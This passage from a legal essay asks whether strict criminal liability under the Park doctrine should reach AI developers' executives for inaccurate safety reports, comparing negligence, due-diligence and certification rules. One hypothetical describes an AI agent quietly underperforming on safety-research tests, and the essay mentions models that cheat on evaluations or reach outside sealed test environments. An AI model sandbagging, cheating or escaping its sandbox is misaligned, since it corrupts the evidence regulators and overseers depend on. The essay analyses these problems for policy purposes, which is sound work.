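2. The officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the inaccuracy or correct it promptly.
3. The officer failed to do so.

The prosecution would not have to prove that the officer knew of the inaccuracy or was careless, but she could argue that preventing it was impossible. The closest existing crime is the Act's ban on false reports about medical devices and tobacco products. The AI offence would not require a shipment, so prosecutors would not have to treat an email as a label, which they did with Indivior.

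An executive's authority should be easier to prove than it was in Park's case, because fewer people handle a safety report than handle food in a warehouse, and somebody senior decides to release it. The state laws would also produce evidence of that authority. A framework must describe the company's internal governance, and an Illinois auditor must assess whether the developer has designated senior people to carry out its safety duties and given them enough power. The framework and the auditor's report could show who was responsible, as Acme's bylaws did in 1975.

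Under *Park*, a developer could not shield its chief executive by naming a junior "head of compliance", because several people can be responsible for the same violation and delegation does not remove the power to intervene. But an executive who runs sales and has no say over testing or reporting would be as safe from liability as the eye-drop company's vice-president in Texas.

As in food cases, the third element would rarely be in dispute. But the distinction between preventing and correcting a violation matters more for documents, because a developer can correct a wrong figure the same day, while a company cannot recall food that people have already eaten. Under *Park*, a quick correction does not excuse an officer who could have prevented the violation, so a legislature that wanted prompt corrections would have to add protection for officers who make them.

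### How accurate can a report be?

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 test tasks and the model solves 20. If the tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, from about 12% to 28%.

If a regulator then tries 100 fresh tasks and the model solves 27, the result does not show that the report was wrong. Two samples of that size from the same model would differ by seven points or more about a quarter of the time. Repeating the original 100 tasks would give better evidence, because it would remove luck in the choice of tasks. A larger test would also give better evidence. With 1,000 tasks, the interval narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%, and a score of 27% on another 1,000 would be very hard to explain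 by chance.

A court could apply strict liability to the statement that a model solved 20 of 100 tasks on 3 May, because it could check the statement against the test log. It would struggle with the claim that the model can solve about 20% of such tasks, which is an estimate from a sample. "The model is too weak to be dangerous" is a judgement that depends on that estimate, the choice of tasks and what an attacker would need.

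Even a report that states only plain facts will probably contain an error if it is long enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026 (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If a report makes 500 independent factual statements, each 99.5% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Such a report would contain two or three errors on average. To cut the chance of any error to 5%, the developer would have to reduce its error rate from one statement in 200 to about one in 10,000.

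In practice, errors come in clusters because one bad spreadsheet can cause errors throughout a table, so an error-free report is somewhat more likely than calculated.

Limiting the offence to material errors reduces the risk considerably. If only one error in 50 is serious enough to affect a regulator's decision, the chance of a material error in the report falls to about 5%. But a chief executive responsible for four such reports a year would have a 63% chance of committing the offence at least once within five years, even though her company got 99.5% of its facts right.

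### Five cases

For example, an analyst might type 26 where the test log has 62, in a table showing how often a model helped with steps towards a biological weapon. This would be a violation, because the figure is false and plainly matters. The head of safety and the chief executive both had the authority to require a check, and could easily have prevented the error by having a program copy the scores from the log or a colleague compare the table with the log. Both officers would be guilty, even though everyone involved was honest. Under the state laws, liability would instead depend on whether the company's checking had been reasonable.

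Suppose a developer reports in March that its model solved none of 50 hacking tasks. In June, an outside tester gives the same model better instructions and more time, and it solves 15. If the March report only described the test and its result, it is still accurate, so there is no violation. If it said the model could not carry out such attacks, it was false from the start, even though nobody knew.

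The chief executive in that second situation might claim that no test available in March would have revealed the truth. That is the strongest form of the impossibility defence for a contaminated medicine, but it is weaker here because a prosecutor could reply that she could have deleted the sentence or reported only what the test had found. In *Hata* the government argued that a food company could always stop selling food, and the court did not decide whether that was enough. Deleting a sentence is a much smaller sacrifice, so a court might well expect it, and the defence would then protect almost nobody who had made a confident claim.

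A legislature could deal with new results separately by requiring developers to update their submissions within a fixed time. Olympus had 30 days to send the FDA further information about infections. The state AI laws provide only that a developer "may" amend an incident report when it learns more. If updates were required, the violation would be missing the deadline, and the officer's guilt would not depend on what anybody could have known in March.

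**An omitted run.** Staff test a model five times, leave out the most alarming result and do not tell the chief executive. The report is misleading even if every number in it is correct. If a model's true success rate is 20% and each test has 100 tasks, the lowest of five scores will on average be about 15%. A team that reported only that score could therefore make the model look a quarter less capable than it is.

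This is the best case for the offence. The chief executive had authority over the testing staff, and she could have prevented the omission with a log that records every run and that staff cannot edit. Under *Starr*, officers must allow for subordinates who fail deliberately, so she would be guilty unless the staff had defeated a good system. Outsiders cannot see the missing run, and prosecutors might never be able to prove that she knew about it. The law would still have to define a run, since engineers often abandon tests because of software faults. The definition could cover every completed run of a listed test on the released version of the model.

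METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the wording of a judgement in Anthropic's August report. The report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

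METR, a non-profit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A prosecutor could not show that the public sentence was false, because both 1.97 and the company's own best estimate were below two. The better charge would be that it was misleading, because it gave the estimate but left out the uncertainty. Even that would be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, since a jury would have to settle a question that the specialists could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain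 how to put it together.

Prosecutors could easily prove that the officer had the authority and ability to prevent the problem, because any senior reviewer could have added a sentence about the uncertainty. But if they can't prove that the submission was inaccurate, there is no violation, and the officer should be acquitted. A narrower rule could require the public version to give the same range as the private one. A court could enforce that rule by comparing the two documents, without deciding how fast the research was going.

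Developers increasingly use AI agents to write and run their tests. An agent might do worse work on safety research than on other work and give no sign of it. For example, on matched coding tasks, it might complete 10% of graded items when its instructions describe the work as safety research, and 16% when they describe it as improving capabilities.

Suppose an agent like that builds a weak test of a new model, the model scores low, and the developer reports that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The score is recorded accurately, but the conclusion is false and material, so there is a violation. The chief executive decides, or can decide, whether agents do this work and who checks it. It would not help her that the agent is not an employee, because she is guilty through her own failure to prevent the violation.

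It is harder to say whether she could have prevented it. With 100 graded items of each kind, a gap between 10% and 16% would usually look like chance. A developer would need nearly 500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The developer could also have people rebuild a sample of the tests, or include tasks it already knew the model could do. METR has found that leading models routinely try to cheat, according to Slabe, which would weaken any argument that nobody in the industry had reason to expect the problem. Cheating is not quite the same fault as quietly doing poor work, but it is a good reason to distrust an agent's results. A court might well treat unreliable agents as a known hazard, rather like rodents in imported spices, and convict an officer who relied on the agent alone. She would have a serious defence if she had paid for independent checks and they had still missed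 the agent's poor work.

### More checking or thinner reports

The threat of conviction would give executives a good reason to improve their records. They could have scores copied automatically from the log to the report, ask a second team to repeat a sample of tests, and keep a complete list of runs. This work is dull, and an executive who could avoid conviction by saying that nobody told her about an error would have less reason to pay for it.

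She could also reduce her risk by saying less. If the imaginary report shrank from 500 statements to 50, with the same accuracy, the chance of any error would fall from 92% to 22%. Cutting statements takes almost no effort, whereas reaching 22% without cuts would require the developer to make its staff ten times more accurate. Replacing "20 of 100" with "low" would also reduce her risk, because "low" is very hard to prove false. A developer could therefore comply by being vague, while a food company has to clean its warehouse or sell less food to reduce its violations.

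Such an offence could lead companies to withhold a lot of detail they now publish. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, and SB 53 encourages fuller disclosure without requiring it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report revealed much that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. According to ai.rud.is, the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The company also changed an earlier risk rating. If a previous submission had described the classifier as fully working, publishing the gap would, under the offence, have amounted to reporting a crime by the company's own officers.

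Companies might also stop looking for old mistakes. Slabe describes how Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed three intrusions into other companies' systems that it had missed. They came from test environments that Anthropic had wrongly believed were sealed. *Park* gives officers a reason to check a report before they file it, but also a reason not to recheck it afterwards, because any error they find is a violation they have already committed.

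Outside reviews would also be at risk, since many depend on the developer's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact its text, but did neither. A company whose executives could be prosecuted over the reviewers' findings might be more likely to use those rights. Review can also lead to corrections without any threat of punishment. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report, and had taken the expected changes into account in an updated review.

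A legislature could limit the damage by prescribing what a submission must contain. If a form required the number of tasks attempted and the number solved, a developer could not answer "low", and leaving the box empty would itself be a violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) already allows New York's regulator to consider additional reporting requirements. To make claims easier to verify, Illinois requires developers to publish their summaries in a format that computers can read. It also gives auditors access to the unredacted versions.

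If developers had to fill in a prescribed form, strict liability would probably make them check the facts on it more carefully. Without one, thinner reports seem more likely, because saying less is an easier way to avoid conviction. This is a prediction from incentives, since nobody has tried such an offence on AI developers. The evidence from drug companies is little help, because the Act also punishes inadequate labelling, so their executives could not reduce the risk of a misbranding charge by leaving most of the label blank.

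### Facts that could carry strict liability

The offence could work for facts that a company's own records establish and that a better test would not change. Each of these facts is closely related to a claim that the offence should not cover.

| Suitable for strict liability | Not suitable |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model the developer tested | Whether a later version is equally safe |
| Which tests it ran, when, and whether people or AI agents ran them | Whether the tests were good enough |
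| How many tasks the model attempted and solved | The model's true rate of success |
| Which completed runs the summary leaves out | How much weight those runs deserve |
| Whether outside evaluators took part, and what the developer redacted | Whether the overall risk is "low" |
| When staff first recorded an event | Whether the event was a "critical safety incident" |

On this list, the mistyped score and the omitted run would be violations, but the overtaken result and the dispute about research speed would not. The agent's poor work would be a violation only if the developer misstated who or what had run the test, or gave the wrong score. This leaves a gap, because a false assurance based on a bad test may do more harm than a typing error. A strict offence could at least require the developer to disclose that an agent did the work, so that a regulator would know to ask how anyone had checked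 it.

Deadlines for incident reports depend on judgement, which makes them less suited to strict liability than they seem. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. One kind of incident involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. If lawyers can disagree about an incident that large, it will not always be clear whether a developer has missed a deadline. A legislature could instead make the deadline run from a simpler event, such as an agent gaining access to a computer outside the test environment.

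## Is it fair to convict an officer who did not know?

An offence limited to facts in a company's own records might work, but it could still make a criminal of an honest chief executive because an analyst mistyped a number. Whether that is fair depends on an argument that judges and scholars developed for food and drugs. It has five premises:

1. The public cannot protect itself from bad food and drugs.
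2. Officers can find out about the danger and act on it.
3. They took their posts freely and are paid for the responsibility.
4. A company that is punished alone will treat the fine as a cost of doing business.
5. The officer's penalty is modest.

Defenders of the doctrine conclude that a court may convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation even without proof that she knew of it or was careless.

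### A public that cannot protect itself

Frankfurter wrote in *Dotterweich* that the Act concerns parts of people's lives that are "largely beyond self-protection" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Federal Criminal Law*). Someone who buys eye drops, for example, cannot test them for bacteria. But inspections, recalls and seizures also protect that buyer without convicting anyone. The buyer's helplessness therefore justifies convicting a blameless officer only if the conviction adds to that protection.

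Herbert Packer, a law professor, argued in *Mens Rea and the Supreme Court* (1962) that punishing people who did not know the facts that made their conduct criminal is both useless and unjust. He thought it useless because such conduct does not show that they are dangerous or that anyone needs deterring, and unjust because they suffer the stigma of a conviction without being morally to blame.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom had already responded to the objection that strict liability is useless in *Strict Liability in the Criminal Law* (1960), which the Supreme Court cited in *Park*. An executive who does not know about the mice still knows about the law, and can take precautions before any mice get in. Wasserstrom suggested that strict liability might make people in a trade more careful, and might keep out those who doubted they could run the business safely. He was defending it only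 against arguments he thought hasty, and did not claim that it was good policy everywhere. His response succeeds if the threat of conviction changes behaviour, but it does not answer the objection that strict liability is unjust.

People are even less able to protect themselves from a misleading AI safety report. A food inspector can walk into a warehouse, and anyone can send a jar of peanut butter to a laboratory. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they cannot see test runs the developer left out of its summary or examine a model it uses only internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, Slabe complained that accountability depended on a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit. A regulator may see only the developer's account of the evidence.

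On the other hand, a wrong report is further removed from injury than a contaminated medicine is. Contaminated eye drops can blind the person who uses them. A wrong report hurts people only if somebody relies on it and makes a worse decision, and the model then does harm that a better decision would have prevented. If each of those three steps had a one-in-five chance, one wrong report in 125 would lead to harm. The harm might be enormous, so even a small chance of it matters, but the low chance makes a typing error in a report a less obvious candidate for the criminal law than a contaminated medicine.

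### The power to find out

Wasserstrom also suggested that strict offences need not punish people at random, because a legislature may have decided that those who choose to carry on an activity, and who hold a special position of control over it, should answer for certain results. That comes close to describing *Park*, decided 15 years later.

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the criminal law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what the penalty for an action is and then decide whether to do it. Excuses such as accident and mistake, which strict liability leaves out, make this possible. If the law jailed everyone who struck another person, including people who tripped, nobody could be sure of staying out of jail by deciding not to hit anyone. Hart compared these excuses with the rules on wills and contracts. A court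 may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed by mistake, because contracts exist to give effect to people's choices.

Hart cared about whether the offender had broken the law voluntarily. He did not think the act also had to be wicked, since plenty of reasonable laws forbid things that are not immoral in themselves, such as breaching a state monopoly on road transport. So a defender of the Park doctrine cannot answer him by pointing out that misbranding is a technical offence that implies no wickedness.

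A better answer is that officers have more choice than the person who trips. They can design the system that prevents violations, and the impossibility defence protects them if they had no power to prevent one. They also know that their industry is regulated. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned Virginia Lambert's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles authorities as a person with a criminal record, because nothing had alerted her to that duty. A drug company's president could hardly claim the same. Frankfurter dissented and predicted that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law" (quoted in Low and Wood, *Lambert Revisited*, 2014).

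But an officer can know her duty and still be unable to perform it perfectly at a reasonable cost. Courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a second sterility test would cost the eye-drop company $400,000 a year and reduce the yearly risk of a $10 million disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $100,000 a year, so a reasonable company might not buy the test. If a contaminated batch then reaches pharmacies, the chief executive is probably guilty under *Park*, because she had the power to prevent it. If she had bought the second test and a contaminated batch still got through, the same question would arise about a third test.

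A defender of the doctrine could reply that a company should spend more than the break-even sum to protect customers who never agreed to the risk. That is a fair argument for a higher standard of care, but a court should still acquit an officer who meets that standard. If her only sure way to avoid conviction is to leave the business, she does not have the kind of choice Hart described.

For an AI executive, the strength of this premise depends on what the report claims. She can make sure that a score in the report matches the log more reliably than any food company can keep out mice. She has much less control over whether the testing was adequate, because she cannot choose to do enough if nobody can tell her beforehand how much is enough. Warehouse managers have long known to seal the doors, set bait and inspect the corners. AI developers have no comparably settled list of steps for finding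 dangerous abilities, and an outside tester with a new method can make careful earlier work look inadequate.

Hart also valued excuses because they limit the damage done by bad laws. He was thinking of Nazi Germany and South Africa, but a much milder version of the point applies to AI reporting. If a legislature writes rules before anyone has settled how to test AI models, it will get some of the rules wrong, and excuses would protect people who break those rules in good faith.

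### Taking the job and the money

Burger wrote in *Park* that the public may expect great vigilance from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. On this view, an executive who does not want the risk can choose a different job.

Accepting a post shows that an executive knew the rule, not that the rule is fair. A cashier who takes a job in a rough part of town accepts some risk of robbery, but does not deserve to be robbed. Even Amy Sepinwall, a leading defender of the doctrine who teaches legal studies and business ethics, lists consent among the "spurious" defences of it in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014).

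When a company does well, people credit its chief executive and the board pays her a bonus, even if the success came from a laboratory she never visited. In *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law* (2015), Sepinwall argues that the executive's commitment to the company justifies this, and also makes her a proper target for blame when the company commits a crime. Sepinwall's claim is that a loyal member of a group gives up the right to be judged separately from it, not that penalties must balance bonuses. An executive who fought hard against the wrong may escape blame. Otherwise, her blame grows with her commitment, measured by the loyalty the company expects or the loyalty she feels, whichever is greater.

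This argument has some merit, since a chief executive who said that her company's drops had blinded people but it had nothing to do with her would seem to misunderstand her job. But a court needs a stronger reason to convict an officer than a board needs to pay her a bonus, because an undeserved conviction uses the power of the state against her, while an undeserved bonus wastes shareholders' money. Loyalty is also a poor guide to who could have prevented the crime. Judged by loyalty, the devoted vice-president in Texas might deserve more blame than a detached chief executive, even though only the chief executive could give orders in Ohio. Sepinwall leaves measuring loyalty to social scientists, and it is hard to imagine a prosecutor proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

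Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, accepts that senior managers can bear serious responsibility for crimes they did not commit. They shape the company's culture, may fail to police it, and accept "lavish compensation" for running the company. But he does not think criminal law can fairly punish them for it, because a large company cannot exist without delegation and risk-taking. He would regulate the company instead, even after the worst failures of management.

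If high pay is the reason an officer should answer for a violation, the natural remedy is taking back some of that pay. The three Purdue Frederick officers gave up a combined $34.5 million, far more than their fines. A law could require such repayments without a conviction.

AI executives have chosen a risky field. Slabe notes that developers' published safety plans set a danger level for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and that current models are getting close to it. No chief executive could claim to be surprised by the danger. But the head of safety also has authority over a safety report, and may have taken the job to make the models less dangerous. Wasserstrom hoped that strict liability would keep unsuitable people out, but this would work only if the people most afraid of conviction were the least competent. They may instead be the most conscientious.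 Drug companies face the same problem when they hire a head of quality.

### Fines as a cost of business

Frankfurter worried that companies would treat fines as a licence fee. Suppose, for example, that a violation earns a company $50 million and the authorities catch one in five. The company profits on average unless the fine is at least $250 million. General federal law allows a fine of twice the gain, but that would be only $100 million here, or an average of $20 million per violation when uncaught violations are included.

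A legislature could solve this by raising the fine. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that shareholders would pay it, while the executives who ran the company might already have left with their bonuses. That is a weakness of company fines, but it is a reason for executives to face personal consequences of some kind, not for convicting those who were not at fault. Sepinwall herself accepts that deterrence alone cannot justify convicting an executive, because "we do not punish innocents solely for the deterrence gains".

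The licence-fee problem looks worse under current AI fines. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be fined. The European Union already uses a simpler remedy, a maximum fine that rises with the company's turnover. A legislature should at least consider larger company fines before making careful executives liable to prosecution.

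### A modest penalty

Hart observed that strict offences were mostly petty and usually led to a fine. Park's $250 fine fits that description, but the prison terms and long exclusions in later cases do not. The premise that the penalty is modest was fairly accurate in 1975 but is much weaker now.

A small fine would not entirely remove the difficulty, because Packer's complaint about stigma applies even to an officer who pays $50. Slabe values criminal convictions partly because they condemn publicly, which an award of damages does not. But people who take a conviction to mean that the officer did wrong will be misled when the officer was careful. If they learn that these convictions don't require wrongdoing, the convictions will lose much of their power to condemn.

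Removing an officer from her post is different from punishing her, at least in principle. An airline can ground a pilot with failing eyesight to protect passengers, without showing that the pilot is to blame. A regulator might similarly remove a chief executive who cannot keep a sterile plant clean. But if the purpose is protection, the regulator should decide whether she is fit to do the job in future, and any ban should end once the danger has passed.

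The exclusion of the Purdue Frederick officers fell short of that. A critical paper published by the Federalist Society points out that the health department could have held a hearing on whether the men were trustworthy but relied only on their guilty pleas, and concludes that the exclusion was really a criminal punishment. A fixed 12-year ban, based on a conviction that did not establish fault, does look more like a sentence than an assessment of fitness.

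A legislature could more easily keep the penalty modest for AI, because it would be writing a new offence. It could rule out prison, cap the fine and avoid any automatic ban. A separate civil procedure could be used to decide whether an executive was able to run a reliable reporting system. But no statute could stop a board from dismissing her after a conviction, or a newspaper from calling her a safety criminal.

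### Unfair rules and unfair choices

People often confuse two complaints about the doctrine. One is that the crime is defined to cover people who were careful, and the other is that officials choose unfairly whom to charge among the people it covers. Brickey defended the strict rule partly because enforcement practice softens it, and prosecutors have seldom charged an officer who was neither involved nor warned. As a result, fewer careful officers are convicted, but they remain guilty in law and depend on a prosecutor's restraint. Redefining the crime as negligence would protect them, but it would not help a careless executive who is charged while an equally careless rival is not.

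Ferzan (2018), in *Probing the Depths of the Responsible Corporate Officer's Duty*, argues that the doctrine only gives officers a duty to act, and that this duty is no more troubling than others in criminal law, such as a parent's duty to feed a child. If the underlying crime requires a guilty mind, the officer must have one too. On her reading, the officer who knew nothing is guilty because the Act defines the misdemeanor without requiring a guilty mind. A legislature could therefore impose the same duty on AI executives and decide separately what mental state the crime requires. However, strict liability is easier to accept for the person who packs the bottles than for someone six levels above, who has to rely on what others tell her.

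To prevent unfair choices, Sepinwall proposes that prosecutors follow three guidelines:

- The company must really have committed a crime.
- The executive must be someone people would credit when the company does well.
- The severity of her punishment should match the blame she deserves.

Under the guideline about credit, people who are officers in name only would escape conviction, but a careful chief executive could still be convicted, because Sepinwall does not think fault is necessary.

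Prosecutors would find it harder to choose defendants fairly in AI than in food and drug law. The FDA oversees many warehouses and can compare violations at one with violations at another. The heaviest duties in the state AI laws fall on a small number of very large developers, whose chief executives are often famous and sometimes in open dispute with the government. With so few cases to compare, an executive who was charged could plausibly say the decision was political, and critics could plausibly say the same if an executive was not charged.

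### Does the threat make companies safer?

Several arguments for the doctrine depend on its effect on behaviour, but there is very little evidence about that effect. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of about 60 studies on deterring corporate crime. Reductions were most consistent where authorities used several measures together, such as inspections, advice and penalties. The effects of single measures were weaker or less certain. This suggests that a new offence for officers would achieve little without inspectors. But the studies covered many kinds of offence and sanction, so they provide almost no evidence on the effect of convicting officers who did not know.

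No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the Park doctrine. It has applied to every food and drug company since 1943, so researchers have no similar companies outside it for comparison. They could compare inspection results before and after a well-known conviction, but there are few convictions to study. If the doctrine has had little effect, that may be because prosecutions are rare, and nobody can tell from so few cases what more frequent prosecutions would do.

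In *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (2019), Hasnas argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and slow efforts to build law-abiding company cultures. One possible reason is that an employee who reports a problem to the chief executive may be creating evidence against her, so a nervous executive may discourage such reports.

Hasnas also compares strict liability with negligence in tort law. Suppose, for example, that reasonable precautions would cut the yearly chance of a violation from 10% to 4%, and prosecutors charge every violation. Under a negligence rule, an executive who takes those precautions reduces her risk of conviction from 10% to zero. Under strict liability she reduces it only to 4%, so she gains less from taking them. But she also has a reason to take further precautions and lower the chance to 3%, which she would not have under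 a negligence rule. Wasserstrom hoped strict liability would encourage this extra care. Which effect is larger depends on how executives behave, and neither writer had data on that.

Slabe raises a different objection, that convicting careful developers might discourage AI work that people want. Strict liability usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if it discourages some of them, but AI has much wider uses. This objection is stronger against strict liability for harm than against an offence of inaccurate reporting, because a company could still build the same model as long as it described its tests correctly.

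Researchers would also find an AI offence hard to evaluate. If one state introduced it and another did not, a developer would probably publish the same report in both, so researchers would have no unaffected reports for comparison.

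## Rules between strict liability and proof of knowledge

A legislature that finds the Park doctrine too harsh on careful officers can choose a standard between strict liability and proof of knowledge. Several existing laws set such a standard. They differ in how much fault they require and in who bears the burden of proof, which can decide a case by itself.

Suppose an AI developer tests a new model five times on tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon. One result alarms the testing team, who leave that run out of the company's safety submission. The head of safety has a second team check every figure against the test records, then signs the submission. But the testers gave the second team its list of runs, so neither she nor the reviewers saw the missing one. Assume the law requires the developer to report every completed run, and the omission is material.

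| Rule | What the prosecution must prove | What the officer must show | Likely result for the head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with an impossibility defence | The omission and her authority | Some evidence that she could not have prevented it, which the prosecution must then disprove | Guilty |
| Strict liability with a due-diligence defence | The omission and her authority | That she probably took all reasonable care | Uncertain |
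| Negligence | The omission, her authority and her carelessness | Nothing | Probably not guilty |
| Knowing false certification | That she signed knowing the submission was false | Nothing | Not guilty |

Under the Park doctrine (the first row), she would almost certainly be guilty, because an automatic log of every run would have exposed the omission.

### Making the accused prove care

The United Kingdom allows a due-diligence defence in food law. A business can commit an offence, even unintentionally, by selling food that is not what the customer asked for. But under section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, the accused avoids conviction by proving that he "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to prevent the offence, whether by himself or by someone under his control. An accused who blames another person must normally identify that person to the prosecutor at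 least seven clear days before the hearing. Section 20 lets a court convict whoever was at fault.

The main offences carry up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Courts have convicted many food businesses under this law and related regulations, but the defence sometimes succeeds. In 1994 the High Court upheld the acquittal of a meat trader who had sold unfit meat, because the trader had relied on an official inspector's check.

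The British rule is milder for directors than for the business. Section 36 of the Food Safety Act makes a director guilty of the company's offence only if the prosecution proves the director's consent, connivance (knowingly letting it happen) or neglect. A legislature would have to go further than that Act, and make officers prove that they took care, to put the head of safety in the table's second row.

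Canadian courts developed a similar defence themselves. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a city was charged with polluting water through its rubbish-disposal contractor. Justice Brian Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada created a category between crimes that require a guilty mind and offences for which care is no excuse. The prosecution must prove the forbidden act, and the accused must then show that they probably took all reasonable care, or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. The decision left the city facing a new trial. Most Canadian regulatory offences now fall into this middle category, according to *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences*. Canadian lawyers call it "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for what American lawyers call strict liability.

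In 1985 the same court held that the Canadian constitution does not allow prison for an absolute liability offence. Under that rule, a court could not have jailed the DeCosters without giving them a chance to prove they had taken reasonable care.

An Ontario case from 1992 shows how the defence can protect one officer but not another. The shoe company Bata had let barrels of chemical waste leak, and prosecutors charged three of its directors with failing to take all reasonable care. The judge convicted the two who had dealt with the plant directly. He acquitted the chairman, who had issued environmental instructions, put an experienced manager in charge and responded properly to the problems that reached him. Under *Park*, the chairman would have had a much weaker case, because he could have ordered the barrels removed.

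The head of safety could make a similar argument, but her reviewers relied on a list from the people whose work they were checking, and an independent list would have cost very little. She would have a better chance if other careful developers worked the same way and no run had gone missing before. Hindsight would be a problem for her, since a missing safeguard looks obvious once someone has exploited the gap. *The Due Diligence Defence*, a Canadian law review article, criticises the use of hindsight to judge precautions in recent decisions, when businesses have to design systems against events nobody has yet seen.

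### Making the prosecution prove carelessness

Under a negligence rule, the jury would hear much the same evidence about her review, but the prosecution would have to prove that it was inadequate. Suppose the jurors think there is a 30% chance that the review was reasonable. She would lose with a due-diligence defence, because she would have to show that the review was probably reasonable, but she would be acquitted under a negligence rule, because jurors who are only 70% sure she was careless still have a reasonable doubt. The verdicts would differ whenever carelessness is likely but far from certain, which may often be the case while there is no settled way to check an AI test.

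The argument for making the officer prove she was careful is that she knows what she did and has the records, while the government would have to reconstruct her system from outside. The argument against is that a jury would have to convict her even if it thought there was an even chance she had been careful. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that risk in *Wholesale Travel* (1991), a misleading advertising case, when it upheld the rule that the accused must prove diligence. *Les défis du droit pénal de l'environnement* (Robert, 1993) criticizes the version of strict liability that emerged from the ruling.

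The existing offence closest to one for AI safety submissions is in the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send an online company an "information notice", and the company must make sure its answers are accurate "in all material respects". Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company then knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information, the named manager is guilty under section 110(4) if he or she failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the company's offence. The prosecution has to prove this failure because it is part of the manager's offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

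The prosecution must therefore prove that the company knew, but not that the named manager did. The testers knew that the submission was incomplete. However, English courts have traditionally treated a company as knowing only what the people senior enough to direct it know, though Parliament has been widening that rule. If the testers were too junior to count, the company did not commit the false-information offence, and the head of safety could not be guilty of failing to prevent it, whatever the quality of her review. Her guilt would then oddly depend on the seniority of the people who deceived her. A legislature could avoid this by requiring proof only that the submission was false and that the officer was negligent.

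The Online Safety Act has a second offence that fits an incomplete answer better. If the notice had asked for every run, leaving one out would be a failure to comply, even if the company did not know about the omission. A manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent that failure faces only a fine. Under section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors must also wait until Ofcom has formally ordered the company to comply and the deadline has passed.

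Section 110 has been in force since January 2024, but there seems to be no public report of a conviction under it. By late February 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 notices demanding information to businesses with American addresses alone, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It has generally fined companies that did not answer. In September, for example, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring a request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. A fine on the company bars any prosecution of its named manager under section 110 for the same failure.

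The threat of prosecution may still work despite the lack of convictions. In *The Online Safety Bill*, a critique written before the law passed, the barrister Sibson (2023) pointed out that British regulators rarely need to prosecute anyone for ignoring a demand for information, because the ordinary penalties already persuade people to comply. Her point also weakens the case for the new offence, as she intended.

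### Signing for the truth

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 906 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each periodic financial report "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was wilful, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*. The US Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets the maximum fine for a wilful violation at $5 million.

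Courts have convicted executives of false certification. Weston Smith, a former finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty to it and other charges in 2003. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of false certification and other charges, even though former finance chiefs testified against him. His acquittal shows that it can be hard to prove what an executive knew, even when the fraud is beyond dispute.

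The head of safety did not know about the missing run, so she would not be guilty of an offence modelled on section 906. American courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but setting up a review is close to the opposite.

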